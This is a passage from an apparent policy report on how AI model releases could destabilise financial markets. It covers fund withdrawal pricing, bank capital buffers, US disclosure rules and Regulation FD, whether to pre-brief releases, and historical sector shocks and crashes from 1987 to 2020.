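Caps on withdrawals also slow forced sales, as they did at Blue Owl's funds, but they still give investors a reason to get out first. Fairer pricing deals with that reason directly. If a fund's loans are really worth $23 a share, paying departing investors $23 instead of $25 leaves the others no worse off. The FSB recommended in 2023 that funds make departing investors bear the costs of their withdrawals, and the FCA has consulted on applying its recommendations in the UK. Fairer pricing works only if somebody can value the loans, which is hardest just after an AI release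 has put the borrowers' future in doubt.

### Bank capital and system-wide tests

In stage 4, regulators try to keep sound borrowers supplied with credit. The UK requires banks to hold extra capital worth 2% of their risk-weighted UK lending, and the Bank of England can lower this requirement in a crisis. A bank with £100 billion of such lending holds £2 billion of extra capital. If the requirement were cut to zero, the bank could lose that £2 billion without having to lend less to meet the rule.

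Vamvakidis and Wu recommend more targeted measures, namely capital and concentration requirements for banks' exposure to AI, private credit and similar sectors. These would help banks absorb the losses described in the previous sections. They could also push more lending to private funds, which disclose less, unless the requirements also cover banks' loans to those funds.

An ordinary stress test measures whether each bank would survive a given shock. In its current exercise on private markets, the Bank instead asks banks and funds what they would do, then examines what would happen if they all did it at once. For example, ten funds might each plan to meet withdrawals by drawing on a credit line, unaware that the same bank had promised money to all ten. This kind of test is best suited to AI shocks because the danger is that many firms react together. However, it depends on firms predicting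 their own behaviour honestly, and few would admit to planning a fire sale.

### What US law requires AI companies to disclose

Anthropic was private when it released the plugins in January 2026 and has been listed since 19 November. Listing brought it under stricter disclosure rules, but these exist to protect a company's own investors, not the shareholders of businesses it may displace.

A listed US company must publish audited yearly accounts, interim reports and the main risks to its business. It must also report certain events within four business days, including major contracts and the departure of its chief executive, so Nvidia had to report Huang's resignation. The release of a new product or model is not one of these events, but stock exchanges expect companies to publish important news promptly. During trading hours, companies are also expected to alert the exchange about ten minutes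 before releasing such news, so that it can pause trading in their shares.

Information is "material" if a reasonable investor would probably consider it when deciding whether to trade the company's securities. Suppose a developer with $50 billion of yearly revenue prepares a legal tool that may earn $50 million, or 0.1% of that revenue. The developer's investors may hardly care, even if the tool could take 15% off the value of a legal publisher. The developer would have no duty to warn the publisher's shareholders. If the publisher is a listed US company, it would have to describe the threat in its own reports once it knew that AI was likely to reduce its sales materially.

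Regulation FD bars listed companies from giving material news only to analysts, fund managers or shareholders likely to trade on it. A company that intentionally tells any of them must tell the public at the same time. The rule exempts disclosures to people who agree to keep the news secret, and it does not cover ordinary conversations with customers, journalists or government officials.

A private company generally does not have to file regular reports or follow Regulation FD, though it may not deceive people who buy its securities. It can therefore show a new model to selected investors months before the public hears of it. Insider-trading law still limits how those investors can trade on what they learn, even in another company's shares. In 2024 a California jury found a drug-company employee liable for buying options on a competitor's shares after learning that the employee's own company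 was about to be sold. An AI developer's employee who bets against software shares before a release could face a similar case.

### Should developers time or pre-brief their releases?

Companies usually publish their results outside trading hours, and AI developers could do the same with major releases. Investors would have an evening or a weekend to test the product before they traded, and leveraged funds would not have to react within minutes.

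Past episodes suggest that the benefit would be small. Anthropic released its plugins on a Friday, and the heaviest selling came the following Tuesday. DeepSeek released R1 on a US market holiday, a week before Nvidia crashed. Holding back the product does not necessarily help either, since software shares fell on news of Claude Mythos even though hardly anyone could use it. A fixed calendar might even do harm by giving investors with private doubts a common date to sell, as in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model. A rule in one country also would not bind developers in another.

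The case for briefing supervisors in advance is stronger. A central bank that knew a powerful accounting tool was coming could ask banks which borrowers sell accounting software and how much margin their hedge-fund clients had left. Regulation FD would not prohibit such briefings. But officials would have to guess which of dozens of releases a year mattered, and few would have chosen the release of 11 plugins for office workers. Each briefing would also increase the number of people who could leak the news or trade on it.

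Briefing selected investors is much harder to justify. It might produce a more orderly fall, because better-informed traders would sell gradually, but those traders would be selling to people who did not know why the price was dropping. Lenders can get most of the benefit from the loan-by-loan checks that some already make, which require no secret information.

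## Historical comparisons: earlier technology shocks and market breaks

The AI sell-offs since January 2025 are too few to show everything that can go wrong, but earlier market shocks show some of the other risks. A statement about genes, a supermarket takeover and a vaccine trial each changed investors' view of whole industries in a day. In 1987, 2007 and 2010, traders who followed similar rules turned limited selling into much larger falls. US exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts after the crash of October 1987, and pauses for single shares after the "flash crash" of May 2010. The dot-com crash did far less damage to the economy than the housing crisis a few years later, largely because of who had borrowed.

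### News that repriced a sector

On 14 March 2000, the *Joint Statement by President Clinton and Prime Minister Tony Blair* (2000) called for free access to raw data from the Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to read all human DNA. Companies such as Celera Genomics were competing with the project and hoped to profit from their own data. Celera's shares fell 25% that day, the Nasdaq biotech index fell more than 12% and the Nasdaq Composite fell 4%, according to CNNfn's *Biotech takes a beating* (2000).

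Many investors sold because of mistaken news reports that the US patent office had decided genes could not be patented, according to BioCentury's *$10.4B knocked off genomics stocks* (2000). The statement had in fact supported patents on gene-based inventions, and little in it was new. An analyst whom Osborne interviewed for the trade publication BioWorld pointed out that free access was already the stated goal of the US government's medical research agency. The analyst thought that most sellers were private individuals and that large institutions had sold little.

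Correcting the mistake did not restore the prices. The biotech index regained only 3% the next day, according to Seachrist. Celera closed at $142 on the day of the statement and fell to about $74 over the next three weeks, a bigger loss than on the day itself. On 5 April, Clinton said that companies should be able to patent discoveries with specific commercial uses, and Celera jumped 56% to $115, as BioCentury's *Clinton* (2000) reports.

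Even after losing 12% in a day, the biotech index was up 37% for the year, which implies a gain of about 56% in the ten weeks before the fall. The Nasdaq had peaked on 10 March, two trading days before the statement, and the Los Angeles Times (2000) dates the start of the biotech slump to about a week before the Nasdaq's. The statement therefore cannot have caused the whole decline, which a year later had reached 47% for biotech shares and 59% for the Nasdaq, according to BioCentury's *Ebb & Flow*. It looks like the kind of event Abreu and Brunnermeier describe, one that reveals almost no new information but gives investors with doubts a reason to sell on the same day.

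*Concentrated Announcements on Clustered Data* (2006), an event study of the genome news that spring, found that biotech shares could be grouped by how they responded to political and scientific events. Shares in companies developing treatments responded differently from shares in companies selling technology.

Amazon's purchase of the grocer Whole Foods is a better parallel for the software sell-off, because in both cases investors feared a powerful new competitor. When Amazon announced the $13.7 billion deal on 16 June 2017, Kroger's shares fell 9.2%, Costco's 7.2% and Walmart's 4.7%, according to Fox Business' *Grocery store stocks plummet after Amazon-Whole Foods deal*. Reuters' *Amazon to buy Whole Foods for $13.7 billion* reports total losses of at least $35 billion across supermarkets, food producers, payment companies and shopping malls. Whole Foods had only about 2.5% of the US grocery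 market, so investors were pricing in what Amazon might do next. They reacted the same way to Anthropic's legal plugin, which few customers had yet tried.

Grocers lost 8% of their market value over the week after the deal, according to Business Insider's *Amazon once again flashes its ability to completely destroy the competition*. *Amazon Cutting Whole Foods' Prices Cost Other Grocers $11 Billion In Value* (Shen, 2017) reports that five rival chains lost another $11 billion after Amazon announced price cuts at Whole Foods on 24 August. Kroger lost more than 40% from January to September, according to Supermarket News (2017). However, it had lost almost a fifth of its value the day before the Whole Foods deal, when it cut its profit forecast, so Amazon does not account for the whole loss.

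A year later the feared loss of customers had not happened. WTVR's *Amazon-Whole Foods one year later* (2018) reports that Walmart's grocery sales were growing at their fastest pace in nine years and that Kroger's online sales had risen 66%. Walmart's shares had passed their pre-deal price by the end of 2017. But the grocers kept their customers by spending heavily on delivery and holding prices down while costs rose, so investors who expected lower profits may have been partly right. Amazon also could not quickly copy Walmart's thousands of stores, and many software companies lack a comparable advantage.

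On 9 November 2020, Pfizer reported that its Covid-19 vaccine was more than 90% effective. Of these cases, this is the closest to a capability announcement, because it was a technical success that promised to make most people better off. Disney, Boeing and Chevron each gained more than 11% that day, while Netflix lost around 9% and the video-call company Zoom almost twice as much, according to Axios' *The winners and losers in the market's vaccine rally* (2020). Delta Air Lines rose 17%, according to The Hustle's *Vaccine hype spurs massive rotation in stock*. Investors had paid high prices for companies that did well when people stayed at home, and the vaccine threatened to end that advantage.

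| | Genome statement | Whole Foods deal | Vaccine result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 14 March 2000 | 16 June 2017 | 9 November 2020 |
| Main losers | Nasdaq biotech index, more than 12% | Kroger 9.2%, Costco 7.2%, Walmart 4.7% | Netflix about 9%, Zoom almost twice that |
| S&P 500 that day | −1.8% | Almost unchanged | +1.2% |
| Afterwards | Biotech shares down 47% after a year | Walmart above its old price within months | Zoom still far below its old price five years later |

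The S&P 500 rose, but some professional investors had one of their worst days on record. Many funds follow momentum, a strategy of buying the past year's winners and betting against its losers. MSCI's *Are Momentum’s Wings Finally Starting to Melt?* reports that its measure of the strategy lost nearly 5% in a day, erasing most of the gains since late February. *Pfizer Vaccine Announcement Puts Momentum in the ICU* (Brown, 2020) reports that the loss in most regions was between seven and ten standard deviations worse than expected. A loss that large would almost never happen if daily returns followed a bell curve, so risk models that assume one can badly underestimate the effect of a single piece of news.

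A fund with $100 million of its own money might hold $200 million of winners and bet the same amount against losers, expecting the effects of a general rise or fall in the market to cancel out. If the winners fell by 5% and the losers rose by 10%, the fund would lose $10 million on the winners and $20 million on the losers, or 30% of its money, even if the index rose that day. BloombergQuint's *Battered Quants Get Shot at Redemption in the Stock Rotation* reported that some such funds, including one run by the investment firm AQR, lost money in November 2020.

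The stock index alone can understate the danger of AI news. During the software sell-off, a fund that had bet on software companies and against banks or energy companies would have lost on both bets while the S&P 500 stayed flat.

None of these three shocks caused a financial crisis, although the genome statement came at the start of a long bear market. The cases are famous because they were dramatic. Many takeovers and drug trials barely move competitors' shares, so the three cases are weak evidence of how often news reprices a sector.

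### Traders who followed the same rules

In October 1987, news started the stock market's fall, but a popular trading strategy called portfolio insurance made it much larger. The strategy was meant to let pension funds own shares while limiting their losses. Each fund followed a computer model, selling some of its shares, or contracts linked to them, as prices fell and buying again as they rose. This could work for one fund, as long as other investors were willing to buy.

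The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), a US government inquiry led by the banker Nicholas Brady, found that share prices fell by about 10% between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October 1987 because of a large trade deficit, rising interest rates and a proposed tax change that would discourage takeovers. Portfolio insurers managed at least $60 billion of shares. Under their models, a 10% fall meant selling at least 20% of that, or $12 billion. They had sold less than $4 billion by Friday evening, so they began the next week with at least $8 billion still to sell. Some other traders guessed this and tried to sell before them.

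On Monday 19 October the insurers sold mainly index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because this was quicker and cheaper than selling hundreds of shares. Their sales pushed the futures price below that of the shares. Traders called arbitrageurs could then profit by buying the futures and selling the shares, which spread the fall from the futures market in Chicago to the stock exchange in New York. Under the insurers' models, lower share prices meant more sales, so the process repeated. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6% that day.

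Trading firms and their banks then had trouble making very large margin payments on time, which could have halted trading. The Federal Reserve promised on Tuesday to supply money to the financial system, and banks kept lending to the firms. The United States had no recession, and the Dow regained its August 1987 peak two years later. The crash reached stage 3 (forced selling) and came close to stage 4 (impaired lending), but the central bank acted before the trouble spread to ordinary borrowers.

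Economists still dispute how much portfolio insurance contributed to the October 1987 crash. Share prices fell sharply in every major market that month, including in countries where hardly anyone used the strategy. That suggests a broader loss of confidence, which sales by portfolio insurers made worse in the United States.

Leveraged exchange-traded funds follow a similar rule. A fund that promises double the daily return has to sell 20% of its assets after a 10% fall, the same share that portfolio insurers were meant to sell under their models. But the amounts are smaller relative to the market. US shares were worth about $3 trillion before the 1987 crash, so $12 billion was about 0.4% of the market. Even if all of today's leveraged funds promised double the return of US shares, they would have to sell only about an eighth as large a share of the market after the same fall, so they are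 unlikely to cause a similar crash by themselves.

Events in August 2007 show that one fund's sales can force others to sell even when the overall market is calm. The funds involved used computer models to choose hundreds of shares to own and hundreds to bet against. Many had independently found similar patterns in share prices, and so held similar portfolios. Khandani and Lo (2007) had no access to the funds' trading records, so in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* they simulated a simple strategy that buys shares that have just done worse than average and bets against those that have done better.

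The simulated strategy lost 6.85% from Tuesday 7 to Thursday 9 August and regained 5.92% on Friday. That loss would be small for an investor without debt, but the funds typically borrowed heavily. A fund with $4 of shares and $4 of short positions for each dollar of its own would have lost about 27% of its own money in three days. The S&P 500 ended the week slightly higher.

Khandani and Lo's explanation has four steps:

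1. A large investor needs to raise cash or reduce risk, probably because of losses elsewhere, such as on mortgages.
2. It sells the shares it owns, which pushes their prices down, and closes its bets by buying back other shares, which pushes those prices up.
3. Funds with similar portfolios lose on both sides, although nothing has changed at the companies concerned.
4. Their loss limits or lenders make them close their positions too, and the losses grow until the selling stops.

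The rapid rebound supports this account, because bad news about the companies would have kept prices down for longer. In a second paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) used individual trade records to look for when the selling began. Their simulations suggest a brief episode on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the morning until 1 p.m. They also found that traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell began withdrawing money on 8 August, so the funds had fewer buyers when they most needed them. The evidence is indirect, and the paper does not identify the fund that sold first.

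For AI, the most worrying part is that the original loss can come from an unrelated market. A fund that lost money on software loans might sell chip shares, or the reverse, and hurt every fund with a similar portfolio. In the autumn of 2026, hedge funds sold AI shares very quickly, but they had time to cut their borrowing before the worst week.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was faster still. Share prices were already falling because of worries about European government debt. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) describes how one institution used an automated program that afternoon to sell 75,000 index futures worth more than $4 billion. The Dow was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest and closed 348 points lower, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Most of the recovery took less than half an hour.

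The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by staff of the CFTC (the US futures regulator) and the SEC, traces the crash to how an automated program decided how fast to sell. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume without adding lasting buyers. If such reselling raises volume from 20,000 to 60,000 contracts a minute, a program with this target increases its own sales from 1,800 to 5,400 a minute.

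Arbitrage then carried the fall from futures to individual shares. Many firms had set their trading systems to pause when prices moved strangely, and as these systems paused, so few buyers remained that some shares briefly traded for a cent. The futures exchange had meanwhile halted trading for five seconds, after which futures prices began to recover. Misunderstood Finance (2010) reprints the official report's conclusion that high trading volume is not a reliable sign that an asset is easy to sell.

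The large seller probably did not cause the 2010 flash crash alone. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to it by placing large orders he intended to cancel. But the crash is still good evidence that simple trading programs can react badly to one another without any new information about companies. It is weaker evidence of a threat to financial stability, because prices recovered before most lenders could have reacted.

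### Dot-com shares and housing debt

The most common comparison for AI is the dot-com boom, when investors paid very high prices for internet companies. The Nasdaq fell 78% from its peak in March 2000 to October 2002, but the recession that followed was mild. The housing crisis of 2007–09 caused the deepest US slump since the 1930s, even though the fall in the wider stock market was roughly similar in both periods.

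| | Dot-com fall | Housing crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the S&P 500 | 49%, March 2000 – October 2002 | 57%, October 2007 – March 2009 |
| Time from old peak until it was regained | About 7 years | About 5½ years |
| Length of US recession | 8 months | 18 months |
| Highest US unemployment | 6.3% | 10.0% |

The main difference is that shareholders bore most of the dot-com losses, while many of the housing losses fell on banks and other lenders. Suppose share prices fall and households lose $10 billion. If they spend three cents less for every dollar lost, spending drops by $300 million. If a group of banks loses the same $10 billion and keeps its assets at 12 times its capital, it has to shrink its assets by $120 billion. The banks would probably make some of that reduction by lending less to sound borrowers. Real banks can raise new capital or accept higher leverage for a time, but few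 investors want to supply capital in a crisis.

Borrowers also behave differently after a fall. If a household with no debt owns $300,000 of shares and they lose half their value, it is poorer but still owes nothing. A household with a $270,000 mortgage on a $300,000 house still owes $270,000 if the price falls to $200,000. It may cut its spending for years to repay the debt, or default and pass the loss to the bank.

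The best evidence that debt makes market falls more damaging comes from *Leveraged Bubbles*, a 2015 study by Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor that compares recessions over 140 years in a group of advanced economies. According to a summary by Biljanovska, Gali and colleagues (2026), output fell by more than twice as much in the recession after an asset-price boom if credit had also grown quickly. The study counts a boom as a bubble if prices rise well above their trend and later fall by more than 15%. House-price bubbles did more damage than share-price bubbles, and were most dangerous when banks had financed them.

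This does not prove that debt caused all of the extra damage. Banks may lend most freely when people are too optimistic about the economy, and that optimism could lead to wasted investment with or without the loans. But debt is the more convincing explanation, because the pattern appears in many countries and periods, and studies of individual crises have found that debt did damage by leading banks to cut their lending and indebted households to cut their spending.

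The result is harder to apply to AI because the study measures credit mainly by bank loans. Much of the money for AI investment now comes from bonds, private credit funds and data-centre leases, so a measure of bank loans could miss the growth in risk.

The dot-com boom also involved more debt than the comparison suggests. Telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cables, and many went bankrupt when demand grew more slowly than they had expected. Financial Wiki's *NASDAQ Crash of 2000* describes a collapse that eliminated hundreds of thousands of jobs. Data-centre companies resemble these telecommunications firms more than they resemble early internet retailers, because they must build and pay for expensive equipment before they know how many customers they will have. However, later owners used the surplus cables for years, while AI chips may soon become obsolete after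 a lender takes them over in a default.

The Federal Reserve softened the dot-com slump by cutting its main interest rate from 6.5% in 2000 to 1% in 2003. In late 2026 it was raising rates to control inflation. It could still cut them after an AI crash, but high inflation would make that decision harder.

### Where AI differs from these precedents

Unlike the Whole Foods deal, which was a single event, new AI models come out every few weeks. Borri and colleagues studied 65 releases in little more than two years, about 2.3 a month. Frequent news can make a large repricing less dangerous by spreading it over time. A fund with $4 of shares for each dollar of its own money would lose all of that money if the shares fell by 25% in a day. If the same fall came in 25 equal steps, and the fund sold enough shares after each one to restore the four-to-one ratio, it would keep about 31% of its money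 and could repay its lender.

The same frequency makes a surprise more likely to arrive when markets are fragile. If releases come at random at the recent rate, the chance of at least one during a single month of fragility is about 90%. Most releases will be harmless, as most have been so far. The steady flow of news probably lowers the risk from an ordinary release, but it does not protect against a rare one that changes expectations far more than the rest.

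The range of businesses that AI might replace raises the risk more clearly. Amazon threatened grocers and some of their suppliers, while the fears of February 2026 reached legal publishing, advertising, travel and payments within days. Lenders usually count on different industries not failing at the same time, and a technology that can do many kinds of office work weakens that protection. The doubt is also harder to remove, because nobody has the authority or knowledge to say which software companies will survive, whereas Clinton could say within three weeks what the government thought about gene patents.

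This breadth is partly reassuring, because AI can cut costs for far more companies than it replaces. Investors may therefore move their money into the companies that benefit, as they moved it into airlines and oil companies after the vaccine news. That would limit the fall in the whole market, but it would do little for a lender whose borrowers are all companies that AI harms.

The AI boom falls somewhere between the two earlier booms in its use of debt. The largest technology companies at first paid for data centres mainly out of profits, which made the early AI boom safer than the telecommunications boom. Their growing use of bonds, leases and private loans has since raised the risk. Even so, the $500 billion of private loans to software-as-a-service companies is less than 5% of the roughly $10.6 trillion that US households owed on their homes in 2007. Much of the money behind risky mortgages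 also came from short-term loans that lenders could refuse to renew within days, whereas most AI-related bonds last for years and private credit funds can limit withdrawals.

It is less certain whether AI traders make history a better or worse guide. Pension funds in 1987 and quantitative funds in 2007 ended up with similar positions without AI, and the program that sold 75,000 futures in 2010 followed a simple rule. A more capable program could buy when a price had fallen too far, which neither portfolio insurance nor the 2010 program could do. But because portfolio insurance models followed known rules, Brady's inquiry could estimate how much the insurers still had to sell. The next trades of thousands of AI agents would be much harder to predict, even for an investigator who had all their instructions.

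Safety features may make a market fall worse. In the flash crash of May 2010, each firm that paused its trading system had a sensible reason, but together the pauses left the market short of buyers. AI agents that stop trading when the news is confusing could have the same effect after an AI capability announcement.
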